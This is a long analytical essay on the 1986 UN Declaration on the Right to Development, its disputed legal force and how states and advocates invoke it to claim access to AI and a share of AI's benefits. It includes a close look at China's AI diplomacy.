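# The UN right to development and the sharing of AI's gains

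## What the 1986 Declaration says and why its legal force is disputed

The right to development is the entitlement of every person and all peoples to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. The United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, proclaimed it a human right on 4 December 1986 in resolution 41/128, the Declaration on the Right to Development ("the Declaration"). Governments have argued ever since about what it obliges anyone to do. For most of that time the arguments concerned debt, trade and aid, but they now also concern artificial intelligence (AI). allAfrica's *Right to Development* (2026), a UN News account of the fortieth-anniversary meeting in New York, reports that world leaders discussed topics ranging from the digital divide to "levelling the AI playing field". The Expert Mechanism on the Right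 to Development, a group that advises the UN Human Rights Council, has also addressed AI in a study.

If poorer countries have a right to AI access or a share of the income from AI, someone has a duty to provide it. Whether the Declaration creates such a duty depends on its wording and its legal status.

### Declarations, treaties and custom

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Customary international law binds states without any signature, but a customary rule exists only where states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A General Assembly declaration is neither a treaty nor a customary rule. On matters like this one, the UN Charter gives the Assembly power only to recommend, so a declaration is a political commitment by the governments that vote for it and does not commit those that vote against it.

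The line is less clear in practice because custom depends partly on what states believe the law to be. Lawyers treat General Assembly votes as evidence of that belief, and so has the International Court of Justice. A declaration that states adopt without dissent, repeat for decades and follow in their conduct can help a rule become customary law. Vague wording and votes against weaken the evidence, and a state that objects openly and consistently while a custom is forming is usually not bound by it.

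The international lawyer Subedi takes a middle position in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introductory note for the UN's legal library. He thinks the right has met the procedural requirements for recognition as a human right, but that the Declaration itself is not legally binding. To support the right's standing, he lists later documents that repeat it, including the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, the Millennium Declaration of 2000 and the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015. Most of the documents he lists are further declarations, which are good evidence that governments like to affirm the right but rather weak evidence that they consider themselves legally bound by it. The main exceptions on his list are regional treaties, above all the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

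### From a new economic order to the vote of 1986

Keba M'baye, a Senegalese jurist, proposed a human right to development in 1972. Two years later, developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to pass the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order, a programme for changing the terms on which rich and poor countries traded, invested and exchanged technology. In February 1977 the UN Commission on Human Rights, the forerunner of today's Human Rights Council, linked the two ideas by recommending a study of the right to development as a human right that would take account of the requirements of the new economic order. In 1979 the Commission added that equality of opportunity for development was "as much a prerogative of nations as of individuals within nations". The preamble to the 1986 Declaration repeats that wording almost unchanged, and much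 of the later dispute is about the claim it makes.

The African Charter, adopted in 1981, was the first binding treaty to include a right to development. Article 22 gives all peoples a right to their economic, social and cultural development and requires states, individually or collectively, to ensure it.

A UN working group of fifteen governmental experts met nine times between 1981 and 1984, with papers from Cuba, the Soviet Union, Senegal, the Netherlands and the United States among others, but by its last session it had got only as far as the preamble and the first four articles. The Commission then sent the unfinished draft to the Assembly, whose Third Committee, responsible for human rights, completed the text in 1986. The Assembly adopted it by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against; Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained.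 The overwhelming majority therefore did not include four of the world's largest market economies, which were among the states that would have had to provide any transfer of money or technology.

### Persons, peoples and states in one text

Article 1 of the Declaration gives "every human person and all peoples" the right to development. It also states that this right implies self-determination, including a people's full sovereignty over its natural wealth and resources. Article 2 describes the individual as the "central subject" of development, who should participate in it and benefit from it.

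Article 2(3) gives states "the right and the duty" to formulate national development policies. States owe the duty to their own populations, and the policies must aim to constantly improve everyone's well-being, based on people's "active, free and meaningful participation" and a fair distribution of the benefits. The right makes sense only if states hold it against other states that might interfere.

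Article 8 covers what a state should do within its own borders. The state is to ensure equal opportunity in access to basic resources, education, health services, food, housing and employment, and in the fair distribution of income. It should also encourage popular participation and ensure that women have an active role in development. A citizen with a complaint against her own government could cite these provisions.

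The duties between states are much weaker. Under Article 3(3), states have a duty to cooperate "in ensuring development and eliminating obstacles to development", and should act in ways that promote a new international economic order. Article 4(1) obliges them to take steps, individually and collectively, to formulate international development policies. Article 4(2) comes closest to providing for a transfer to developing countries, calling international cooperation "essential in providing these countries with appropriate means and facilities". It doesn't specify how much should be given, who should give it or what the facilities are, and it presents outside help as a complement to developing countries' own efforts. The Declaration also assigns responsibility inconsistently. Article 3(1) makes states primarily responsible for both national and international conditions, while the preamble gives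 primary responsibility for a people's development to that people's own state.

The 1986 Declaration clearly bars governments from sacrificing people's liberties for growth. Article 6 states that all human rights are indivisible, calls for equal attention to civil and political rights and to economic, social and cultural ones, and lists failure to observe either group among the obstacles to development. Article 9 rules out any reading that would give a state a right to violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the two Covenants of 1966, the treaties that turned the Universal Declaration into binding law. The preamble adds that promoting some rights "cannot justify the denial of other human rights and fundamental freedoms".

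The Declaration gives persons, peoples and states a place, and governments start from whichever suits them. New Zealand, speaking also for Switzerland in 2024, said that each state must realise the right for its own citizens. According to Zhang (2026), in *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*, the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei told the anniversary meeting that all *countries* have an equal right to pursue development. At the same meeting Burundi, for the African Group, spoke of inequalities "within and between" countries, which fits both readings. On New Zealand's reading, the government of a poor country mainly has duties to its own people, whereas China's reading gives that government a claim on others. Subedi thinks individuals hold the right and the state is the primary duty-holder, but he allows that states might also bring claims under it against other states and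 perhaps against the international community as a whole.

### The Vienna consensus and the votes since

In 1993 the United States changed its position and joined a consensus declaration at the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. The declaration reaffirmed the right to development as "universal and inalienable" and as an integral part of fundamental human rights. The same paragraph provides that lack of development does not justify abridging internationally recognised rights. This looks like a bargain in which developing countries got the recognition that the United States had refused in 1986, and Western governments got the safeguard into the body of the text. The 1986 Declaration had stated that safeguard most plainly in its preamble. Like the 1986 Declaration, the Vienna text is not a treaty.

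The consensus has not held. The UN General Assembly's *The right to development* (2024), one in a series of regular resolutions on the subject, passed on 17 December 2024 by 132 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions. About 71 per cent of the states that voted or abstained supported it, compared with about 94 per cent for the Declaration in 1986. The two votes are not quite comparable, because the 2024 resolution also took note of a proposed treaty that several governments dislike. New Zealand, for example, opposed the resolution but said that it fully supported the goal of realising the right. Even so, the decline weakens the argument that the right has become customary international law.

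The Assembly adopted the next resolution, 80/207, on 18 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, a press summary of meetings earlier that month, reports the European Union's regret that votes had been called on nearly every human rights text that used to pass by consensus. The United States explained there that it had withdrawn from many negotiations and voted against texts it considered "performative, divisive and irrelevant". It was referring to the Third Committee's texts in general, so the remark is evidence of a wider American retreat, not of a new argument against the right to development.

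### The draft covenant

Supporters have tried to settle the question of legal force by writing a treaty. Work began in 2018, and a first draft appeared in January 2020. A working group of the Human Rights Council, the 47-state body in Geneva, then negotiated the draft over four rounds. In 2023 the Council, in resolution 54/18, sent the draft International Covenant on the Right to Development to the General Assembly for discussion, negotiation and adoption. Zamir Akram, who chaired the working group, told the Assembly's Third Committee in October 2024 that "a certain group of countries belonging to the Global North" had dissociated themselves from the process, according to a transcript in Global Policy UN Watch's newsletter *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development* (2024). States of the Global South had finished the text without them.

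The draft covenant has remained with the General Assembly. In October 2024 Pakistan called for its adoption during the session then under way, but it was not adopted. A draft Council resolution tabled on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement (United Nations, 2025) still recalled the Movement's support for sending the covenant to the Assembly. *At UN, Uganda pushes for binding covenant on right to development* (Masaba, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 Uganda, speaking for the Movement's 120 members, urged the Assembly to proceed to the "consideration, negotiation and subsequent adoption" of the covenant. The Council had made nearly the same request three years earlier. China also supports a treaty.

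Adopting the covenant would give the right to development the same legal form as the 1966 Covenants, but its reach would be narrower, at least at first. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and the governments that withdrew from the drafting include those whose cooperation is most needed. If only developing countries ratified the covenant, its obligations would fall mostly on them.

### The objections and the replies

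Some of the resistance is to the right itself, not just the treaty, and that resistance predates the Declaration. In 1985, the American political scientist Jack Donnelly published *In Search of the Unicorn*, a critique arguing that the right had no basis in law or moral theory.

One complaint is that it is unclear who owes what. The United States told the Third Committee in 2024 that the right has no agreed international meaning and appears in none of the core human rights conventions. Chile, which abstained, wanted "total clarity about the content and scope of this right" before anyone drafted a binding text. Subedi, who is sympathetic to the right, concedes that the Declaration does not unequivocally specify the obligations that flow from it. The usual answer is that states bear the duty. A UN task force has specified that they do so when they act with others in global and regional partnerships,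 when their own policies affect people outside their jurisdiction, and when they make policy at home.

That establishes who bears the duty but not how much each must do. Because the duty falls on all states together, with no rule for dividing it, each is free to say that it has done its part. Mihir Kanade, a member of the Expert Mechanism who chaired the covenant's drafting committee, replies that states which treat cooperation as optional are disputing the UN Charter itself. He has a point, because the Charter is a treaty, and in Articles 55 and 56 every member pledged joint and separate action to promote economic progress and development. But a pledge to act in cooperation with the UN is much weaker than an obligation to hand over any particular thing, and his argument doesn't show how one would lead to the other.

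The United States also objects to who holds the right. "States do not have human rights", its delegate said; they guarantee them to individuals, and this right "appears to protect states instead of individuals". Kanade responds that both 1966 Covenants open with a right of *peoples* to determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development. So a government that has ratified either Covenant has already accepted a collective right that includes development. This answer to anyone who rejects group rights altogether seems hard to contest.

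It does not fully answer the American objection, though, because a people is not the same as its government. The Covenants protect a people's freedom to pursue its development, mainly against interference, but they do not give human rights to the state that represents that people.

Western governments worry most that the right will be used to excuse repression. The United States says the resolutions elevate "the process of development above human rights". The European Union said in the same debate that states may never use lack of development as a pretext for failing in their obligations, and New Zealand and Switzerland said that no level of development is a precondition for meeting them. The text clearly supports the right's defenders on this point, because the preamble, Articles 6 and 9 and the Vienna paragraph all forbid what the critics fear. How governments use the text is a separate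 question. Egypt told the committee that human rights should not become a condition on developing countries' access to finance. China calls subsistence and development rights "of paramount importance", according to Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026), though China's envoy added that different types of rights deserve equal importance. No court or committee enforces the Declaration, so a government that cites Article 4 and ignores Article 6 faces no legal penalty.

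Critics also suspect that the right is a claim to aid under another name, and some supporters give them reason to. Pakistan described the right as "fundamentally linked to the availability of resources" and then asked for development assistance and financial reform. The European Union pointed out that it had provided €95.9 billion in official development assistance in 2023, 42 per cent of the world total, which suggests that it regards aid as its own policy and not as the payment of a debt. South Africa answered that states should support developing nations "not from charity or misplaced obligation" but out of a commitment to global justice. Global Issues' *The right to development* (2026), a republished UN News explainer, expresses the same idea in its subtitle, "equity, not charity".

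The slogan is a weaker answer than it sounds. Equity differs from charity because the recipient can demand it, and at present no recipient can. But the suspicion is also a little unfair, because although Article 4(2) openly asks for help, much of what developing countries seek under this heading is not aid. They want changes to lending rules, debt and the governance of international finance, and an end to sanctions imposed without Security Council approval.

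Kanade believes that some of the opposition is simply "a political stand" meant to derail the process. That may be true of some delegations, but it fits Chile poorly, since Chile is a developing country that asked for a clearer text and a broader consensus.

### The Endorois case

Where a treaty makes the right to development binding, the right has proved definite enough to decide a case. In the 1970s Kenya removed the Endorois, a community of herders, from their ancestral land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. Two organisations took the case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the African Charter. In November 2009 the Commission found that Kenya had violated several articles of the Charter, including Article 22, which sets out the right to development.

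The Commission held that the right to development requires both a fair process and a real improvement in people's lives. It found that Kenya had failed on both counts, because it had not consulted the Endorois adequately or given them a reasonable share of what the reserve earned. The Commission used the 1986 Declaration, which is not binding, to help define the participation required by the binding African Charter. It recommended that Kenya return the land, pay compensation, pay the community royalties from existing economic activity and ensure that its members benefited from jobs in the reserve. The Commission has no means of enforcing these recommendations.

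The case shows that the right is clear enough to apply. The Commission could identify a people, a government that owed them a duty, a loss and income to share. But the government was the community's own, and the income came from land that had been theirs. The Commission also applied Article 22 between states in its 2003 decision on the Democratic Republic of the Congo's complaint against Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda, but the wrong there was armed occupation and the plunder of Congolese resources. Neither case required the Commission to decide whether a state that has taken nothing from another people must share with them what it has made itself.

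## How the right is turned into a claim on AI's benefits

Kenya owed the Endorois something because it had taken their land. A claim that rich countries or companies owe poorer ones a share of AI usually lacks a starting point of that kind, so its supporters have to get from a general right to a particular debt by another route. They seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but it runs roughly like this:

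1. Every person and all peoples have a right to take part in, contribute to and enjoy development.
2. AI is becoming a condition of development.
3. Exclusion from AI therefore obstructs the right.
4. Someone must therefore remove the obstacle or share the gains.

Step 1 is secure as a political commitment and, under the African Charter, as law. Elsewhere its legal force is disputed. The later steps have other problems that would remain even if every state ratified the draft covenant.

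### Whether AI is a condition of development

The case for step 2 begins with what AI can do for health, schooling and new industries. *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025), by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes pilot projects that use AI to support maternal care on remote Pacific islands and to screen for tuberculosis in India. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) adds that societies that adopt AI early may gain an advantage over those without the infrastructure for it. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports a similar warning from a UN panel in July 2026.

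These cases show that AI is useful, but step 2 is a stronger claim. They also count against it, because the pilots run on mobile devices and often don't need broadband, so a country could get that sort of benefit without owning a data centre. Other places lack infrastructure rather than AI. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that telemedicine tools for rural areas may need steady electricity and a reliable connection, and a clinic without power would gain little from a better model.

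Some campaigners for the right to development doubt step 2 for a different reason. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice's *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025) argues that AI owned by foreign corporations can set development back. A taxi driver's knowledge of local routes loses its value once she must follow an algorithm, and advice that favours a company's own products replaces farmers' knowledge of soil and seeds. If that is right, more access to the same systems would make poor countries more dependent. Alexandra Xanthaki (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, makes the related objection that people keep hailing AI as transformational while sidestepping the measures needed to make its use comply with human rights.

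A weaker version of step 2 is probably still defensible. It says that AI is an important means of development, and that some fields, including scientific research, are getting hard to pursue without it. But this version supports a weaker conclusion, because a state does not obviously violate a right by failing to supply one of several useful means.

### When exclusion becomes a violation

Kriebitz and colleagues give step 3 its most careful treatment. They start from the position that states must make access to AI and its benefits equitable, inclusive and environmentally sustainable. They think the AI divide, which they describe as a gap in computing power, skilled labour and data infrastructure, already hinders the right to development. Their boldest claim is that the structural exclusion of people or nations, "for instance, through restrictions in international trade", can count as an obstacle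 to realising human rights. They also give the example of legislation that blocks access to AI resources.

Kriebitz and colleagues infer that human rights require equal opportunities for individuals and nations to take part in developing and using AI. They add that, because countries start from such different positions, each should also be free to choose its own development strategy and its own way of engaging in AI governance. Equal opportunity is a demanding standard. A ban on selling chips to a country denies it an opportunity, but so in a sense does a price that only a few companies in the world can pay. The paper offers no test to distinguish the two.

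They are more cautious about whether exclusion could be a violation, and leave open whether some AI models will become so basic that denying people access to them breaches human rights. They compare the question with earlier proposals for rights to electricity and internet access. They think a minimum standard of access to basic AI systems might follow from existing rights: the rights to information and to share in scientific advancement, both in the Universal Declaration, and the right to development. But they warn that scholars have criticised the creation of new human rights for its effect on existing law, so the extent of any such standard "requires careful consideration". They also concede that governments have made little progress in defining what the right to development obliges states to do about AI.

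The caution is justified, because many obstacles to development, such as drought or a shortage of engineers, are not violations. A violation requires someone to have failed in a duty, and step 3 does not identify anyone who has.

Step 4 is supposed to do that, but it combines two very different demands, removing obstacles and sharing gains. A government can remove an obstacle by ceasing to do something, such as refusing export licences, but to share gains it has to hand something over. The Declaration supports the first demand more strongly, in Article 3(3), than the second, for which Article 4(2) offers only general wording.

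Kriebitz and colleagues use climate law to explain why richer states should do more. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, every state is answerable for climate change, but what each must do depends on its capabilities. The analogy works only in part. Rich states accepted emissions targets by ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, and there is no such treaty for AI. Emissions also directly harm people in other countries, whereas a company does not harm countries that lack an AI model merely by building one.

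IT for Change, an Indian non-governmental organisation, and its co-author avoid this difficulty by arguing that AI companies did take something. In their account, American corporations captured the data of the world's majority and now sell back products made from it, much as colonies once exported raw cotton and imported textiles. That brings the case closer to the Endorois', because the claimants helped to produce the income they want to share. It also bases the claim on what people contributed rather than on what they need.

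### Access, capability, a voice and a share of income

"AI's benefits" can mean at least four things, and a government or company could grant one of them while refusing the rest.

*Access* is the ability to use systems that someone else has built. It is the cheapest to provide. A company could offer it through a free service, but could also withdraw that service. A minimum standard for basic AI systems would be a claim to access, as would the submission's proposal that communities whose data contributed significantly to a model should get preferential or free use of it.

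*Capability* is the ability to build, adapt and run AI systems oneself, with the chips, electricity, data and trained people this requires. The equal opportunity that Kriebitz and colleagues want includes capability because it extends to developing AI. The South Centre wants capability too, and asks that the Global Digital Compact, an agreement UN members adopted in 2024, lead to technology transfer without intellectual property barriers or "restrictive end-use requirements" that impede local adaptation. A state that sold chips only for approved uses would provide some capability but would not fully meet that request.

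*A voice in the rules* costs rich states much less money, though it may reduce their influence. It also combines two claims, because a government's seat in UN negotiations does not give its citizens a say. Juan Grigera of King's College London makes a similar point about the UN Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, which presents AI's future as a shared choice. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises his objection that a worker dismissed by an algorithm has no part in that choice.

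*A share of income* is the most ambitious claim and has the least support in the Declaration, where the duty of fair distribution concerns what a state does at home. In its submission, IT for Change asks developers to share revenue with the communities whose data trained their models. Working out who is owed what would be hard, since one model may draw on material from almost everywhere. Payment in proportion to data would also be unfair to speakers of under-resourced languages. Kriebitz and colleagues note that AI systems perform worse in such languages, including Navajo and Sorbian, yet their speakers would receive the smallest shares because they have supplied little of the training data.

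The submission cites a binding treaty on plant genetic resources as a discouraging precedent. The treaty gives seed companies easier access to crop material, and in return they are meant to share the benefits. According to the submission, the industry uses the material but doesn't contribute to the benefit-sharing fund, and it treats digital genetic data as exempt. The submission concludes that AI rules would have to be enforceable and require prior consent and disclosure of where data came from. It also proposes public-interest exceptions to trade secrets and suggests that states consider obliging large technology companies to share datasets of high social value.

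### The Expert Mechanism's study

IT for Change and the South Centre both wrote for the Expert Mechanism, which had planned a study of AI, regulation and the right to development. By the time the UN Human Rights Office issued its *Call for input for EMRTD study* (2025), "cultural rights" had replaced "regulation" in the study's title. Klentiana Mahmutaj, the Albanian member of the Expert Mechanism, wrote the study.

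Mahmutaj explained her concerns at the group's October 2025 session, which Farge and Bochnakian describe in *Ensuring Development for All*, written for the Geneva International Centre for Justice. She said that AI can help artists work and reach audiences, but can also use their output to make imitations that undercut their income. She thought that voluntary commitments often fail to keep up with the technology and the industry's growing dominance. She wanted evidence on how people participate in, contribute to and share fairly in cultural and creative development. Her wording is close to that of Article 1 of the Declaration, applied to culture. It is easier to apply to a musician whose recordings were used to train a model than to a country that cannot buy chips.

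Her draft, A/HRC/EMRTD/13/CRP.1, is dated 13 April 2026, and the Expert Mechanism discussed it in New York on 22 April. Nathan Walker, who co-wrote the paper by Kriebitz and colleagues and founded the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University, was one of the invited respondents. He read the draft as a call to act on the right to development, not only to renew commitments to it. He also urged the drafters to look at AI through the experience of the people most exposed to abuse. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) put the final version, A/HRC/63/40, on its programme for 14 September. The study's recommendations create no duties unless states take them up.

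In its submission, the South Centre asked for a legally binding instrument on business and human rights, with remedies against transnational companies. It also asked for mandatory disclosure of training data, fair compensation for data, and enough freedom for developing countries to write their own rules. Submissions from the Association for Progressive Communications and Derechos Digitales, two digital rights groups, called for feminist and culturally aware AI policy, according to CADE's *AI, cultural rights and development*.

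Governments' general statements at the same sessions suggest how they would divide over such requests. In October 2025, Ethiopia called for a trading system that promotes technology transfer, while the European Union repeated its reservations about a binding instrument on the right to development. The day before the AI discussion in April, Bangladesh asked for technology transfer "on concessional terms", according to UN Transcripts' *1st Meeting, 13th Session of the Expert Mechanism* (2026). The EU, without addressing any particular country, described individuals as the holders of the right and states as its duty-bearers, which leaves little room for one government to make a claim against another.

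On 6 October 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The resolution calls for technology transfer, knowledge-sharing and access to open models, but it does so in the preamble, where the stated purpose is to let developing countries participate fully in AI-related discussions and processes. Because this mostly supports giving those countries a say in those discussions and processes, governments that would have opposed a duty to transfer technology could accept it.

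### A university without computing power

A hypothetical case shows how the argument holds up against particular parties. A public university in a low-income country wants to train a model that recognises crop diseases from photographs and explains the treatment in two local languages. It needs a few dozen advanced chips, or the same capacity rented from a cloud provider, but cannot get either. The university is asking for the capability to build its own model because no existing service does this.

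The university's researchers and students could bring a claim against their own government, relying on the state's duties at home under Articles 2(3) and 8(1) of the Declaration. They would have a good claim if the ministry had reserved the country's only computing cluster for a university favoured by the ruling party. If the state is party to the African Charter, they could also rely on Article 22 of the Charter and take the case to the African Commission.

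The claim fails if there is no computing cluster to share. The government can answer that it has to pay for clinics and power lines first, and nothing in the Declaration ranks computing above them. The researchers can demand a fair policy and a say in making it, but they cannot demand that the government provide the chips.

Suppose a chip manufacturer agrees to sell and its government refuses the export licence. The claimants could identify a specific act by a specific state, and they would cite Article 3(3), with Article 4(2) in support. This case is closest to the trade restrictions that Kriebitz and colleagues have in mind, and China makes a version of this argument against American export controls.

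Even so, a general duty to cooperate does not oblige a state to permit a particular sale. The exporting state will say that it is protecting its security, and the Declaration has no rule for weighing security against development. If the university could not have afforded the chips anyway, the refusal did not cause its exclusion, and lifting the restriction alone would not end it.

A claim against **a foreign AI company** has almost no basis in the Declaration, which addresses states. Article 2(2) comes closest to placing a duty on anyone else, but it gives the responsibility for development to all human beings, which excludes companies. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but compliance is voluntary, as Kriebitz and colleagues observe.

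The Expert Mechanism tried to fill this gap in a 2023 study. It divided the duty to cooperate into duties to give notice, to consult and agree, to assist, and to repair harm, according to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2023), a summary of the Council's debate. But the study concerned foreign companies operating in a host state. That includes a mining firm with a pit in the country, but not a cloud provider that has never done business there, and the university's complaint is that the provider is absent. The draft covenant might eventually help, because the United Nations' *Third Committee Underscores Need for Legally Binding Tool* (2023), a press summary, describes it as also directed at businesses.

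The university would have a stronger claim if the company had trained a model on the university's archive of crop photographs. It could then argue that it contributed to the model and ask for free use or a share of revenue. But it would first have to prove that the company used the archive, and developers often don't disclose their training data.

### The right to share in scientific progress

The researchers have another legal basis, which is in some respects better. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. One of the two 1966 Covenants, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, turned this into a binding right in its Article 15(1)(b), which covers the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Anyone relying on this right does not have to show that AI is a condition of development,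 because AI is plainly an application of science.

The UN committee that monitors the Covenant interpreted the right in 2020, in General Comment 25. Hubert (2026), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, divides the right into participation in science, access to its benefits and protection from its harms, and is most interested in participation. She observes that communities can sometimes block a data centre, but by then private companies have already decided what the technology is for and whose interests it serves. She argues that the Covenant obliges states to inform the public and seek its views before consequential technologies spread widely. This duty gives citizens a stronger claim to be heard than anything in the 1986 Declaration, because it binds the state. Hubert places the duty primarily on states and says only that AI companies may have responsibilities too.

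Using Article 15 to claim computing power raises some of the same problems. Under Article 2(1) a state must work towards the Covenant rights to the maximum of its available resources, so a poor government can still argue that it lacks the means. The same provision mentions "international assistance and co-operation, especially economic and technical", and General Comment 25 urges developed states to support science in developing countries. Rich states have generally resisted reading this as a duty to make any specific transfer. An optional protocol lets people complain to the committee, but only about a state that has accepted the protocol and has jurisdiction over them. Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their own scientific and creative work, which helps the artists in Mahmutaj's study but gives some developers a counter-argument.

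Unlike Article 15, the right to development belongs to peoples as well as individuals and directly concerns the international economic order. It therefore suits a government that objects to the terms of trade better than it suits a researcher who wants a computer. The university's staff would have a stronger claim against their own government under the Covenant, if that government has ratified it. The Covenant would not help them against the United States, which signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

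## How China uses the right in its AI diplomacy

China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 2001, so its diplomats could base arguments about AI on Article 15 of that covenant. In human rights debates, they prefer to invoke the right to development. Yet the founding text of China's AI diplomacy, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 ("the 2023 Initiative"), mentions neither Article 15 nor the right to development. Chinese officials explicitly linked AI to the right to development only in other speeches, and the wording changed as they did so.

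### 发展权 in official doctrine

The Chinese term for the right to development is 发展权 (*fazhan quan*). Officials usually pair it with a right to subsistence, which the government put first in a 1991 white paper on human rights. The fullest account of the doctrine is *The Right to Development: China's Philosophy, Practice and Contribution*, which the State Council Information Office published in December 2016 for the Declaration's thirtieth anniversary.

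The white paper calls subsistence and development "the primary, basic human rights" and describes safeguarding the right to development as "the precondition" for realising economic, social and cultural rights and for obtaining civil and political ones. The paper's preceding sentence is more balanced, saying that other rights also create the conditions for development. But a precondition has to come first, and that is hard to reconcile with Article 6 of the Declaration, which calls for equal attention to both groups of rights.

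The white paper also says that the right belongs not only to individuals but also to "the country, the nation and the entire population". It supports this by quoting the Declaration's preamble, which calls equality of opportunity a prerogative of nations. Article 1, however, names persons and peoples as holders of the right, not countries. (The usual Chinese word for country, 国家, also means the state.) The white paper's account of history helps to explain why it adds the country. It blames foreign invasion, together with a corrupt ruling class, for China's poverty from 1840 to 1949, and describes those years as a struggle for the right to development. On this account, the typical violator is a foreign power that holds a country back, and the typical defender is the country's own government.

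China took a version of this doctrine to the UN Human Rights Council. In June 2017 the Council adopted resolution 35/21, on the contribution of development to the enjoyment of all human rights, by 30 votes to 13 with 3 abstentions. China reintroduced the text in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and Western governments voted against it each time. Hardly anyone denies that development helps people enjoy their rights, but opponents were troubled that the title mentioned only this contribution. The Vienna consensus of 1993 had recognized the right to development while also warning that underdevelopment does not justify restricting human rights.

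### The 2023 Initiative, clause by clause

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Its central statement is that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The Initiative also calls for sharing knowledge and releasing AI on open-source terms, and opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions imposed without Security Council approval. It calls for assistance to developing countries and a greater voice for them.

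The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, differs from the English in ways that matter to the argument.

| Clause | Official English | Chinese, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Countries "should have" equal rights to develop and use AI | Countries all have (都有) the right to develop and use AI equally |
| Open source | "We call for" collaboration to share knowledge and open-source AI | Encourages (鼓励) the same |
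| Exclusive groups | Opposes forming them to obstruct other countries' AI | Opposes forming them to obstruct it maliciously (恶意) |
| Monopolies and coercive measures | Opposes using them to create barriers and disrupt supply chains | Opposes using them to create barriers to development (发展壁垒) and maliciously cut supply chains |

The Chinese version describes the right as already existing, while the English version makes it a goal. The Chinese version uses softer language on open source and condemns obstruction only when it is malicious, which leaves room for a government to defend its own restrictions.

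Neither the English nor the Chinese version contains the terms "right to development" or "human rights", or refers to the Declaration. The English phrase is respect for "the rights and interests of humanity", and the Chinese uses 权益, a general word for rights and interests, rather than 人权, human rights. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Ambassador Zhang Jun asked for the text to circulate under five General Assembly agenda items, which also leave out human rights and cover technology for development, information security, cybercrime and biological weapons.

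The 2023 Initiative still resembles the 2016 white paper in its wording. The Initiative calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" in AI. The white paper called for equality of "rights, opportunities and rules" in international economic cooperation, to ensure that all share the right to development. The repetition suggests that the Initiative's drafters were extending an existing complaint about the world economy to AI. It doesn't prove that they had the Declaration in mind, because the phrase is common in Chinese economic diplomacy.

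### When states hold the right

The Declaration and the 2023 Initiative both mention development, but the Declaration gives a right to persons and peoples, while the Initiative gives an equal right to states. Researchers at the university that wanted chips to train its crop-disease model could cite the Declaration against their own ministry. They could not cite the Initiative, because it gives the right to their government. The government could invoke the Initiative against a foreign state that refused an export licence, without having to show that the researchers would ever get the chips. And because the Initiative gives the right to countries of every social system, a government can claim it regardless of how it treats its people.

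The change has an advantage for China too. American diplomats object that states do not have human rights, but this objection does not apply to the 2023 Initiative, which never calls its equal right a human right. Equality between states is already law under Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, but it has never required one state to sell its goods to another. The Initiative's clauses against blocs and coercive measures require only that nobody obstruct a country's AI. Its clause on assistance goes further but, like Article 4(2) of the Declaration, does not specify an amount or a provider.

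Chinese scholars have not read the text mainly as a rights document either. The American legal scholar Backer (2024) collected several of their essays in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案*. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thinks its main purpose is to prevent risks, and treats national AI policy as a matter for each sovereign state. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations comes closer to a claim about distribution. She warns that AI may widen the gap between North and South, and argues that it should not be winner-takes-all. But she advises developing countries to take the initiative themselves, and doesn't say that anyone owes them anything.

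### From the Initiative to an organisation in Shanghai

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a non-binding text drafted by China on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Capacity-building is the UN term for helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern a technology. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution and it was adopted without a vote, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Five months later, 25 states voted against the Assembly's resolution on the right to development. Governments that reject a right, or the treaty that comes with it, will readily endorse cooperation, and China got its consensus by asking for cooperation. The text calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which is much milder than opposing coercive measures.

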